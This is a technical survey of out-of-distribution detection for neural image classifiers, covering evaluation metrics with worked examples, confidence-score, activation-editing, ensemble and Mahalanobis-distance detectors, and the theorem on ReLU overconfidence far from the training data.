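# Out-of-distribution detection: confidence scores, comparison with training data, and gradient signals

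## The task and how detectors are measured

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the problem of recognising when an input to a machine-learning model differs in kind from the model's training data. An ordinary classifier assigns every input one of the labels it was trained on. A network trained to sort photographs into cats and dogs will therefore label a photograph of an airplane "cat" or "dog", and it may give that label a high probability. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They explain that if the airplane contains features that separate cats from dogs, the network can misclassify it with confidence, however little it resembles either animal. An OOD detector is an added check that flags such inputs so that a person can look at them or the system can withhold its prediction.

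Research under the name "out-of-distribution detection" began with *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), which showed that a classifier's highest class probability tends to be lower on unfamiliar inputs. The shared benchmark *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) covered 40 methods, and work continues in 2026.

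### What counts as out-of-distribution

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. Taken literally, this definition makes almost every input OOD, because even a new camera or a change of season alters the distribution. Researchers therefore distinguish two kinds of change.

Under covariate shift, the inputs look different from the training data, but the correct label is still one the classifier was trained on. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of dogs on grass and then shown a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. The distribution of inputs, $P(X)$, changes, while the relation of label to input, $P(Y|X)$, stays the same. Under semantic shift, the input belongs to a class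 absent from the training data, such as a fox shown to a classifier trained on cats and dogs, so no available label is correct. Tamang and colleagues write this as a change in $P(Y|X)$, while *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) writes it as a change in $P(Y)$. Both formulas are meant to describe the appearance of new classes, but neither does so exactly; $P(Y)$, for example, also changes when dogs become more common than cats.

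Most detectors are meant to detect only semantic shift. Zhang and colleagues count a blurry image of a dog as ID because "dog" is still the correct answer, and a detector that rejects the image discards a prediction that might have been right. Yang and colleagues allow exceptions. In medical imaging, for example, a hospital may want the model to refuse any scan that differs from its training data, whatever the scan shows.

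Zhang and colleagues could find no formal definition of OOD data in earlier work, so they supplied one. Roughly, a distribution is OOD if nearly all of its probability lies in a region of possible inputs and labels where the training distribution has practically none. By this definition, pictures of cars are OOD for a dataset of animals. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) applies a stricter working rule to individual test images, counting an image as OOD only if it contains no object from any known class, even in the background. Under that rule, a photograph of an airplane with a dog on the tarmac is not a valid OOD test image for the cat-and-dog classifier.

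Semantic shift also varies in degree. Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the training data, as a fox resembles a dog, while far-OOD inputs, such as the airplane, do not. The border between them is a matter of judgement. Zhang and colleagues drew it by content for small-image benchmarks. ImageNet's thousand classes are too varied for that, so there they classed the test sets on which existing detectors performed worse as near-OOD.

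Several related fields study unfamiliar inputs under other names. Yang and colleagues describe anomaly detection as treating all normal data as one group, without needing to sort it into classes. A typical use is finding defective parts on an assembly line. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, add that the training data may already contain some anomalies. An anomaly can also be a rare but genuine member of the training distribution, in which case there is no distribution shift. Open-set recognition is much closer to OOD detection, since both require a classifier to label the known classes correctly and reject unknown ones. They differ mostly in how they are tested. Open-set researchers usually split one dataset, for example by training on six of the ten handwritten digits and holding back the other four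 as unknowns. OOD researchers keep the whole dataset as ID and use other datasets as outliers. They also permit extra training data, which open-set work discourages.

### From image to gradient

What a detector can notice depends on where in the classifier it looks. Take a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which reaches the network as 3,072 numbers. The network's layers transform these step by step into a feature vector, the list of activations that enters the last layer. For a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image network, it has 512 entries. The last layer takes weighted sums of the features and produces one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

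$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

where $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$. Suppose the airplane gives the cat-and-dog classifier logits of 4 for cat and 1 for dog. Softmax then yields about 95% for cat and 5% for dog. Logits of 14 and 11 would yield exactly the same probabilities, because softmax keeps only the differences between logits and discards their overall level. A detector that reads logits thus has information that one reading probabilities lacks.

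After the forward pass, one can also run the computation backwards to get a gradient. A loss function measures how far the output lies from some target, and its gradient is how fast the loss would change with a small change in each number of the network or the image. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights. With ten classes and 512 features, the last layer alone has 5,120 weights, so its gradient has as many entries. At test time the correct label is missing, so a gradient-based detector needs a substitute for it. GradNorm, for example, measures how far the softmax probabilities lie from a uniform distribution and takes the gradient of that quantity with respect to weights near the output. The gradient with respect to the input instead has one entry per pixel value. ODIN, introduced in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang,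 Li and Srikant, 2017), uses this gradient to alter the image very slightly in the direction that raises the top probability, then takes that probability from the output as its score.

The main families of detectors read different parts of this chain:

| Family | What the detector reads | What it needs besides the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Output scores | Logits or softmax probabilities | Usually nothing |
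| Comparison with training data | Features | Class averages and spreads, or stored training features |
| Gradient signals | Gradients with respect to weights or input | A target in place of the missing label |
| Training on example outliers | Usually the output again | A set of outliers and further training |
| Generative models | The input itself | A separate model of how probable inputs are |

Detectors in the first three families are mostly post-hoc, meaning that they work on a finished classifier without retraining it.

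### From score to decision

Whatever it reads, a detector condenses it into a single number, the OOD score $S(x)$, and compares that number with a threshold $\lambda$:

$$\text{accept } x \text{ as ID if } S(x) \ge \lambda, \text{ otherwise flag it as OOD.}$$

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual way to choose the threshold $\lambda$. One computes the scores of a collection of ID inputs and sets $\lambda$ so that a high share of them, typically 95%, score at or above it. With 1,000 ID images, 950 pass and the 50 lowest-scoring ones fail. The procedure is attractive because it uses no OOD data, and nobody knows in advance what unfamiliar inputs will turn up.

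The choice fixes the rate of false alarms at about 5% for every detector, as long as new ID inputs resemble the ones used to set the threshold. Detectors then differ only in how many OOD inputs fall below the threshold. Even when the threshold is set on ID data, a method's other settings may have been tuned on outliers from the test datasets. Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN's other settings on 1,000 images held out from each OOD dataset, then tested on the rest of that dataset. Zhang and colleagues regard this practice as a source of overoptimistic results, and their benchmark reserves a separate set of outliers for tuning.

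### AUROC and FPR95, worked by hand

Papers most often report two metrics, AUROC and FPR95. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen ID input scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD input, counting ties as half. FPR95, the false-positive rate at 95% true-positive rate, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. Better detectors have higher AUROC and lower FPR95.

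A small invented example makes both concrete. Twenty ID images receive these scores:

0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.93, 0.92, 0.91, 0.90, 0.89, 0.87, 0.85, 0.83, 0.81, 0.79, 0.76, 0.72, 0.68, 0.61, 0.40

To keep 95% of them, which is 19 of 20, the threshold goes at 0.61. Five OOD images then arrive:

| OOD image | Score | ID images that score higher | Result at threshold 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
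| A | 0.94 | 5 | Accepted |
| B | 0.74 | 16 | Accepted |
| C | 0.65 | 18 | Accepted |
| D | 0.52 | 19 | Flagged |
| E | 0.30 | 20 | Flagged |

The detector accepts three of the five OOD images as ID, so FPR95 is 60%. For AUROC, there are 20 × 5 = 100 pairs of one ID and one OOD image. The ID image has the higher score in 5 + 16 + 18 + 19 + 20 = 78 of them, so AUROC is 78%.

The two figures can move quite independently because AUROC averages over every possible threshold, while FPR95 uses only one. If image A scored 0.80 instead of 0.94, ID images would score higher than OOD images in nine more pairs and AUROC would rise to 87%, but A would still pass the threshold and FPR95 would stay at 60%. If instead image C scored 0.60 rather than 0.65, AUROC would rise by only one point while FPR95 fell to 40%. A detector that assigns random scores has an AUROC of 50% but an FPR95 of 95%, since a threshold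 that keeps 95% of ID inputs then also keeps 95% of OOD inputs.

A detector with a good AUROC can therefore still accept many out-of-distribution inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed a rough scale, which they called debatable, that rates 80% to 90% as "good". In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) ran ODIN on a classifier of small everyday images and tested it with photographs of house numbers. Its AUROC was 89.9%, at the top of the "good" range, but with the threshold set to keep 95% of the everyday images, it still accepted 51% of the house numbers.

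### Two conventions that share a name

The meaning of "false positive" depends on which class is treated as positive, and the field has never agreed on that. Liang and colleagues and Sun and colleagues treat ID as positive, which gives the FPR95 defined above. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, treat OOD as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged as OOD when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs.

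With the invented scores above, catching at least 95% of the five outliers means catching all five, including image A at 0.94. The detector must then flag every image that scores 0.94 or less, including 15 of the 20 ID images. This gives an FPR95 of 75%, whereas the other convention gave 60% for the same detector and scores. Converting one figure into the other requires the underlying scores.

The two versions differ in which error rate they hold fixed. Treating ID data as positive fixes the false alarm rate and measures the share of outliers the detector misses. Treating outliers as positive fixes the share detected and measures the false alarm rate, which a safety engineer may well care about more. But this second version sets its threshold using the outliers, and a deployed system does not have those beforehand.

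Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found both conventions in common use, along with papers that never state their choice. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) adds that studies cite one another while switching between the two without comment. Papers still differ. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) takes ID as positive, while *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning, sets its threshold on the anomalous data.

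AUROC does not depend on which class is treated as positive. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that swapping the classes and reversing the sign of the score leaves every pairwise comparison unchanged. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), a third common metric, does depend on the choice of positive class, and also on the proportion of outliers in the test set, so its values are hard to compare across papers.

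The direction of the score varies too. Zhang and colleagues use a higher score to mean "more likely OOD", whereas Sun and colleagues do the opposite. From here on, a higher score always means "more like the training data", and ID is the positive class. Unless noted otherwise, FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted.

### The datasets that recur

Much of the evidence comes from a few image datasets. A researcher picks one as ID, uses a classifier trained to recognize its classes, and draws outliers from the others. The dataset roles below follow Zhang and colleagues.

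| Dataset | Contents | Usual role |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplane, bird and truck | ID; near-OOD for CIFAR-100 |
| CIFAR-100 | The same number and size of images in 100 other classes | ID; near-OOD for CIFAR-10 |
| ImageNet-1K | About 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes | ID |
| SVHN | Digits cropped from photographs of house numbers | Far-OOD for CIFAR |
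| Textures | 5,640 images of 47 kinds of surface pattern | Far-OOD for CIFAR and ImageNet |
| iNaturalist | 10,000 photographs of 110 plant species, selected from a larger nature collection | Far-OOD for ImageNet |
| SSB-hard | 49,000 images in 980 categories from the larger ImageNet-21K | Near-OOD for ImageNet |
| NINCO | 5,879 images in 64 classes | Near-OOD for ImageNet |

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are hard to tell apart because both come from the same parent collection. Their images look alike, so style gives a detector little help and it has to rely on content. Some of the content is also similar, since CIFAR-10 has a truck class and CIFAR-100 has a pickup truck class. Bitterwolf and colleagues created NINCO after finding ImageNet objects in many of the test sets then in use, and they inspected every image in it by hand.

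## Confidence scores read from the model's output

### The highest class probability

The oldest OOD score needs no computation beyond the classifier's ordinary forward pass. It is the probability of the predicted class, usually called the maximum softmax probability:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k p_k$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed using a classifier's highest softmax probability as a confidence score, but warned against taking the number literally. Softmax exponentiates the logits, so a modest lead in the logits becomes a large lead in probability, and the output is seldom close to uniform even for meaningless inputs. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its top probability averaged 91%. The score was still useful because a detector only needs familiar inputs to score higher than unfamiliar ones, even if the probabilities aren't accurate. Real digits usually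 scored higher than the noise, giving an AUROC of 90%.

The same score reached an AUROC of 95% for a CIFAR-10 classifier and 91% for a CIFAR-100 classifier when the outliers were photographs of scenes. It did worse when the outliers resembled the training data, with an AUROC of 75% for newsgroup posts on five subjects withheld from training and 61% for a grammar tagger trained on newspaper text and run on weblogs. Even so, Salehi and colleagues described the baseline as "nontrivial to surpass" in 2021.

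The top probability also helps detect ordinary misclassifications. On CIFAR-100, a correctly classified image scored higher than a misclassified one in 87% of pairs. This is useful in a system that withholds doubtful answers, but it makes a low score ambiguous. The input may show an unfamiliar object or a familiar one near the border between two classes. Much of the later work on output scores tries to distinguish these two cases.

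### ODIN: a high temperature and a small change to the image

ODIN adds two steps to the baseline. In the first, it divides every logit by a constant $T$, the temperature, before applying softmax:

$$S(x;T) = \max_k \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Researchers often calibrate a classifier with a temperature $T$, chosen so that answers given with 80% probability are right about 80% of the time. For ODIN, Liang and colleagues instead tried temperatures up to 1,000, which push the probabilities so close together that they no longer indicate how confident the classifier is. With logits of 10, 4 and 3, for example, raising $T$ from 1 to 1,000 lowers the top probability from 0.997 to 0.335, barely above one third. The tiny differences that remain are still enough to rank inputs.

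A high temperature changes how images rank by confidence because it gives weight to classes that barely affect the ordinary softmax score. Suppose a photograph of a dog gets logits of 10 for dog, 8 for cat and −2 for truck, while an unfamiliar image gets 8, 5.3 and 5.3. Both have a top probability of 88%. But the top logit exceeds the others by an average of 7 for the dog and only 2.7 for the unfamiliar image, so the dog scores higher at a high temperature. Liang and colleagues saw this pattern in a network trained on CIFAR-10, where a dog image produced a high logit for cat and much lower ones for vehicles, while an outlier produced one large logit and several smaller ones close together.

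Their analysis uses a Taylor expansion of the softmax score for large $T$. Let $U_1$ be the average gap between the top logit and the others, and $U_2$ the average squared gap. Inputs then rank approximately by

$$U_1 - \frac{U_2}{2T}$$

Familiar images tend to have a larger $U_1$, which raises their score, but at any given $U_1$ they also tend to have a larger $U_2$, which lowers it. Raising $T$ shrinks the $U_2$ term without shrinking the $U_1$ term. In the experiments, the benefit levelled off above a temperature of about 100, as expected from the formula.

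ODIN's second step is the slight change to the image mentioned earlier, in the direction that raises the top probability:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log S(x;T)\big)$$

Each pixel value moves up or down by the same small amount $\varepsilon$. To a first approximation, the log of the score rises by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Liang and colleagues found that this sum tends to be larger for familiar images, even when a familiar and an unfamiliar image start with the same score, so the step raises the scores of familiar images more. It requires a backward pass and a second forward pass for every input. If $\varepsilon$ is too large, the approximation fails, which makes detection worse.

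The two steps together cut FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% for a DenseNet, a densely connected image network, trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on crops of ImageNet pictures. For a Wide ResNet on the same data, FPR95 fell from 38.9% to 23.4%. Detection of near-OOD inputs hardly improved. When Liang and colleagues trained a DenseNet on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and used the other 20 as outliers, FPR95 fell only from 84.1% to 81.1%.

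These figures also depend on the tuning with outliers described earlier. Liang and colleagues reported that the choice of tuning images appeared not to matter, but *Generalized ODIN* (2020) points out that the procedure selects a separate $\varepsilon$ for each outlier dataset. A deployed detector has to use a single value for all inputs. The paper modifies the search for $\varepsilon$ so that it needs no OOD data.

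### What softmax discards

*Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) reports that, according to follow-up research, temperature scaling works by bringing the softmax score closer to the logits, an idea that led to scores computed directly from the logits. However, softmax discards the overall level of the logits, and no temperature can recover it.

Four invented inputs to a three-class network show what this means. The last column is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits.

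| Logits | Top probability | Maximum logit | Log-sum-exp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 4, 3 | 0.9966 | 10 | 10.0 |
| 3, −3, −4 | 0.9966 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 12, 12, 1 | 0.50 | 12 | 12.7 |
| 4, 1, 0 | 0.94 | 4 | 4.1 |

Each of the first input's logits is 7 higher than the second's. Their probabilities are identical, and so is their average gap of 6.5, so raising the temperature would not separate them either. If the network tends to produce higher logits for things it was trained on, the first input is more likely to be familiar, but softmax discards that evidence.

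In the third row, two classes tie, as could happen if a network gave husky and malamute equal logits for a clear photograph of a husky. The top probability is only 50%, so the baseline ranks this image below the fourth input, whose logits are all low. Ranking by the maximum logit reverses the order.

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, proposed the maximum logit as a score for exactly this reason:

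$$S_{\text{MaxLogit}}(x) = \max_k z_k$$

Datasets such as ImageNet contain many classes that look alike, so a classifier often spreads its probability over several of them even when the object is familiar. CIFAR-10 has few such classes, and the new score raised average AUROC there only slightly, from 90.08% to 90.22%. The average rose from 85.2% to 87.2% with ImageNet as the training set, and from 76.0% to 85.8% with Places365, a collection of 365 types of scene.

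The Places365 result somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because much of the gain came from computer-generated blobs, on which AUROC rose from 72% to 98%. On photographs of scene types absent from training, it rose from 61% to 64%. A more practical advantage is that the maximum logit works for classifiers that assign several labels to one image and so have no single set of probabilities summing to one. Hendrycks and colleagues used it to reach an AUROC of 90.3% on MS-COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with several objects each. Applying softmax to the logits lowered that by 19.6 points.

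### The energy score

The table's last column is the score that Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, introduced:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_k \exp(z_k)$$

The name "energy score" comes from physics-inspired models in which probable states have low energy. Liu and colleagues define the energy as the negative of this score, so a familiar input should have low energy and a high score. The largest term usually makes up most of the sum, so the score is usually close to the maximum logit. It rises further above the maximum logit when several classes have high logits, as in the husky example.

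A short identity links it to the baseline:

$$\log \max_k p_k = \max_k z_k - \log \sum_k \exp(z_k)$$

The log of the top probability is the maximum logit minus the energy score. If both are higher for familiar inputs, the subtraction cancels the difference a detector could use. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a CIFAR-10 photograph and an image of a house number. The network gave them top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, which barely distinguish them, while their energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

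Replacing the top probability with the energy score, which has no settings to tune, cut average FPR95 across six outlier datasets from 51.0% to 33.0% for a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. Average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and the top probability had the higher AUROC on surface textures and house numbers. In this experiment, the energy score helped mostly near the threshold used for FPR95.

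Why should familiar inputs have higher logits at all? Liu and colleagues argue from the training loss. For an image of class $y$, the loss is

$$-\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_k \exp(z_k)$$

Reducing the training loss pushes the correct logit up and the others down. Since the largest logit dominates the energy score, "Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" concludes that training raises the score of the training images. The paper describes energy as aligned with the probability density of the inputs.

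The argument explains a tendency but does not guarantee it. If one adds 7 to every logit, the first term of the loss falls by 7 and the second rises by 7, so the loss doesn't change. Two networks can therefore fit the training data equally well and give identical probabilities for every input, yet have very different energy scores. Keeping the overall level of the logits helps when it happens to follow familiarity, but when it varies for other reasons it is noise, and discarding it, as softmax does, gives a better detector.

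### Reading the smaller probabilities

Another group of scores stays with the probabilities, or with gaps between logits, and gives more weight to the classes that lost. The natural starting point is entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when every class has an equal share. Liu, Lochman and Zach (2023), in *GEN*, use a generalised form of it. The software documentation DEEL's *Generalized Entropy* gives the formula, which with the sign reversed so that familiar inputs score higher is

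$$S_{\text{GEN}}(x) = -\sum_{j=1}^{k} p_j^{\gamma}(1-p_j)^{\gamma}$$

The sum runs over the $k$ largest probabilities, and the recommended exponent is $\gamma = 0.1$. Leaving out the smallest probabilities makes the score less sensitive to minor variations.

An exponent this small greatly magnifies small probabilities. A class with a probability of one in a million contributes about 0.25 to the sum, and a class with a probability of one in a thousand contributes about 0.50. The score therefore depends strongly on how close to zero the probabilities of the remaining classes are. In the table above, the ambiguous husky has a GEN score of −2.05 and the fourth input has a score of −2.15. GEN thus ranks the husky as more familiar, as the maximum logit does, while the baseline uses the same probabilities and ranks the two inputs in the opposite order. GEN cannot separate the first two inputs because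 they have the same probabilities.

*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proposes LogitGap, a score equal to the average gap between the top logit and all the others. The average logit is often similar for familiar and unfamiliar inputs, but unfamiliar inputs produce a lower maximum and higher values for the rest, so their gap is smaller.

That is the quantity $U_1$ from the analysis of ODIN eight years earlier, now used directly as a score. The paper proves that LogitGap does better than MCM, a top-probability score with a temperature, once the temperature exceeds $2(K-1)$, where $K$ is the number of classes. For ImageNet's thousand classes, that threshold is 1,998. At such high temperatures, softmax already ranks inputs almost entirely by their average gap, so the theorem by itself implies little about the size of the improvement. The practical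 gain is that LogitGap has no temperature to set.

### Editing activations before scoring

The scores described so far use the network's logits unchanged. Other methods first modify the features and then compute a score, usually energy, from the resulting logits.

Sun, Guo and Li introduced ReAct in 2021. Its rationale is that unfamiliar inputs can set off a few abnormally strong activations, which then inflate the logits. ReAct caps every feature at a limit $r$:

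$$\bar{\phi}_i = \min(\phi_i, r)$$

ReAct caps each feature at a limit $r$ before the last layer computes the logits. With $r = 1$, features of 0.5, 0.8 and 6.0 become 0.5, 0.8 and 1. A common choice of $r$ caps 1% of the feature values computed on the training data, so ReAct needs some access to that data or to statistics from it.

ASH, short for activation shaping, removes activations at the other end. It sets all those below a chosen percentile to zero. In the ASH-B variant the remaining ones all take the same value. In ASH-S they keep their proportions but are multiplied by a factor computed from the input itself:

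$$\exp\left(\frac{\text{sum of activations before pruning}}{\text{sum of activations after pruning}}\right)$$

Suppose the activations are 6, 3, 1 and 0, and only the top two are kept. The sum is 10 before pruning and 9 after, so the scaling factor is exp(10/9), or about 3.04, and the new activations are 18.2, 9.1, 0 and 0. SCALE, a later method, computes the same kind of factor but skips the pruning, so the third activation becomes 3.0 instead of 0. Both methods rely on familiar inputs tending to receive larger factors than unfamiliar ones.

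Because the last layer is linear, multiplying all the features by some factor multiplies the logits by the same factor, apart from the layer's constant terms. A detector can therefore scale the logits directly. *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic, 2024) does this without needing training data. Djurisic and Liu had also worked on ASH, and the team developed the new method partly because many existing detectors perform worse when moved to a different network architecture.

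### The same scores on 44 classifiers

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, showed how serious that problem is by running a range of detectors on 44 publicly available ImageNet classifiers and averaging FPR95 over five outlier datasets. The table gives results for the output scores and activation-editing methods on two pairs of classifiers, and the average over all 44. The classifiers in each pair have the same architecture but were trained differently. All figures are percentages of outliers accepted.

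| Classifier | Top probability | Maximum logit | Energy | GEN | ReAct with energy | ASH-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B, pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21K | 41.7 | 37.3 | 40.1 | 32.6 | 36.0 | 88.5 |
| ConvNeXt-B, without that pretraining | 61.4 | 70.2 | 90.9 | 60.1 | 86.9 | 99.5 |
| ResNet-50, contrastive training | 54.0 | 48.4 | 47.3 | 53.5 | 42.1 | 40.6 |
| ResNet-50, standard model | 72.0 | 75.8 | 95.9 | 65.4 | 99.4 | 80.3 |
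| Average of 44 classifiers | 52.7 | 49.0 | 53.0 | 43.6 | 51.0 | 90.7 |

On average, energy did no better than the top probability it was meant to replace, but its results varied widely between networks. It beat the top probability on the ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive loss, which pulls the features of each class together, and was no better than random scoring on the standard ResNet-50. One would expect this if the overall level of the logits reflects how familiar an input is in some networks but not in others. GEN, which does not use the overall level, had the best average in the table. The comparison suggests that much of the reliable information in the output is in how the network distributes the small probabilities.

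On average, ReAct did slightly better than plain energy, but on the standard ResNet-50, where plain energy was already useless, it did worse. ASH-S did far worse than both, with an average FPR95 of 90.7%. On 25 of the 44 classifiers, its FPR95 exceeded 95%, which is worse than random scoring. But on the contrastively trained ResNet-50, ASH-S had the lowest FPR95 of any method that Müller and Hein tested.

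The literature describes this problem more than it explains it. Djurisic and colleagues mention difficulty in transferring between architectures, and the formula for ASH-S suggests one possible cause. Pruning the lowest activations makes sense when all activations are zero or positive, because the lowest are then the weakest. Many newer networks, including ConvNeXts and vision transformers, also pass on negative activations. In these networks, the lowest values may be strong signals, and the ratio of the two sums in the formula can become meaningless. Training evidently matters as much as architecture, since ASH-S accepted twice as many outliers on one ResNet-50 in the table as on the other, although both have only non-negative features.

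### Why a network can be certain far from its data

All these scores work only if the output changes in some way when an input is unfamiliar. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for a large class of networks the softmax output changes in the wrong direction, with confidence approaching 100% as inputs move far away from the training data.

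The theorem concerns networks with ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network can have fully connected, convolutional and residual layers and the usual forms of pooling. Take almost any input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. Then for some class $k$,

$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} p_k(\alpha x) = 1$$

The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network is piecewise linear. The points where units switch between zero and positive output divide the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region the network multiplies its input by fixed weights and adds constants. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one never returns to it. A ray from the origin therefore changes regions only finitely many times and then stays in the last one.

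In that last region, each logit is a straight-line function of $\alpha$. The class with the largest slope eventually has the largest logit, and its margin over the others keeps growing. Suppose there are two classes, with slopes of 0.5 and 0.2 and equal constant terms. At $\alpha = 10$, the gap between their logits is 3 and the top probability is 95%. At $\alpha = 30$, the gap is 9 and the top probability is 99.99%. The probability rises because the input has been scaled up, even though the input looks no more like the winning class.

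The theorem requires that no region give two classes exactly the same weights, because the gap between their logits would then never grow. Hein and colleagues consider this condition almost certain to hold in any normally trained network. The phrase "almost any input" excludes directions in which two logits happen to have the same slope.

Temperature scaling does not help, because it divides every gap by $T$, so the classifier reaches the same confidence $T$ times farther out. Hein and colleagues conclude that no technique operating on the classifier's output can identify such inputs. For scores that use the level of the logits, this goes slightly beyond what the theorem proves, because the theorem does not determine whether those scores rise or fall. If the largest slope is positive, the maximum logit and the energy score grow without limit, and the input looks increasingly familiar. If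 all the slopes are negative, both scores fall without limit, and a detector would flag the input.

A more important restriction is that $\alpha$ must be able to grow indefinitely. Pixel values have a fixed range, so an image cannot move arbitrarily far from the training data, and the theorem does not strictly apply to it. Hein and colleagues tested how much this limit protects a classifier. They scaled up random noise until the network was 99.9% confident, which for CIFAR-10 typically took a factor of 8.1, and then clipped the pixel values to the valid range. The network still gave 99.9% of the resulting images a confidence above 95%. Valid images can therefore produce the same failure, but these were built to provoke it, and the theorem does not predict how often an ordinary photograph of an unfamiliar object will do so.

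This behaviour comes from the architecture. Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks, which compute their output from distances to stored points, become almost equally unsure of all classes far from the training data. In a ReLU network, training can only move the problem farther from the data. When they trained the CIFAR-10 classifier to be unsure about noise, the scaling factor needed for 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3, and the share of overconfident valid images fell to 3.4%.

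### Ensembles and Bayesian averaging

A single network's probabilities mix two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty arises when the image is so ambiguous that even a perfect classifier could not predict its label with certainty. Epistemic uncertainty arises when the training data don't determine how the network should respond to the image. Deep ensembles are an attempt to separate the two by training the same network several times from different random starting points and comparing the outputs.

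The Bayesian version of the idea begins with a probability distribution over all possible settings of the weights, given the training data, and averages the predictions over it:

$$p(y|x) = \int p(y|x,\theta)\,p(\theta|\text{data})\,d\theta$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights. This integral is impossible to compute exactly for a large network, so practitioners average over a few samples of $\theta$. The members of an ensemble can roughly substitute for these samples. Monte Carlo dropout takes less compute because it uses a single network and switches off random units during repeated forward passes.

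With $M$ members, where member $m$ gives probabilities $p_m$ and their average is $\bar{p}$, the entropy $H$ of the average splits into two parts:

$$H(\bar{p}) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{average doubt of each member}} + \underbrace{H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

Suppose two ensemble members both give 50% to cat and 50% to dog. The averaged prediction is 50:50, with an entropy of 0.69, all of it in the first term (the members' average entropy). If instead one member gives 90% to cat and the other gives 90% to dog, the average is still 50:50 with an entropy of 0.69, but the first term is only 0.33 and disagreement supplies the other 0.37. A detector based on the averaged probabilities gives both cases the same score, whereas one based on disagreement, with the sign reversed so that agreement scores high, flags only the second.

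Measuring disagreement between ensemble members partly solves the problem identified by the ReLU theorem. Far from the training data, each member becomes certain of one class, but different members can predict different classes. If three of five members predict cat and two predict dog, the average is 60% cat and 40% dog, and all the uncertainty comes from disagreement. If all five predict cat, the average is 100% cat and the disagreement is zero, exactly as for a clear photograph of a cat. The method depends on the members generalising differently where they lack data, but nothing ensures that they will, since they share an architecture and a training set. A five-member ensemble also needs about five times as much computation to train and run as a single model.

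Hein and colleagues already held in 2018 that ensembles, dropout and temperature calibration improve confidence estimates on familiar kinds of input but cannot be used to detect unfamiliar ones. They cited a study of disease detection in support.

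## Distance from the statistics of the training classes

A classifier's output can grow more confident as inputs move away from the training data. A detector that compares an input's features with those of the training images avoids this problem, because its score falls as the distance between them grows. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proposed the version that most later work builds on. The method describes each class by the average of its feature vectors and scores an input by its distance to the nearest average.

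### Class means and one shared covariance matrix

Setting up the detector takes one pass of the labelled training set through the finished network. Let $\phi(x)$ be the feature vector of input $x$. The first step averages the vectors of the $N_c$ training images in each class $c$:

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\phi(x_i)$$

The second step subtracts from every training vector the mean of its own class and computes a single covariance matrix from all $N$ differences:

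$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(\phi(x_i)-\mu_c)(\phi(x_i)-\mu_c)^\top$$

This matrix records how widely features vary around their class means and which of them vary together. At test time, the detector computes the squared Mahalanobis distance from the input to every class mean and keeps the smallest:

$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = -\min_c\,(\phi(x)-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\phi(x)-\mu_c)$$

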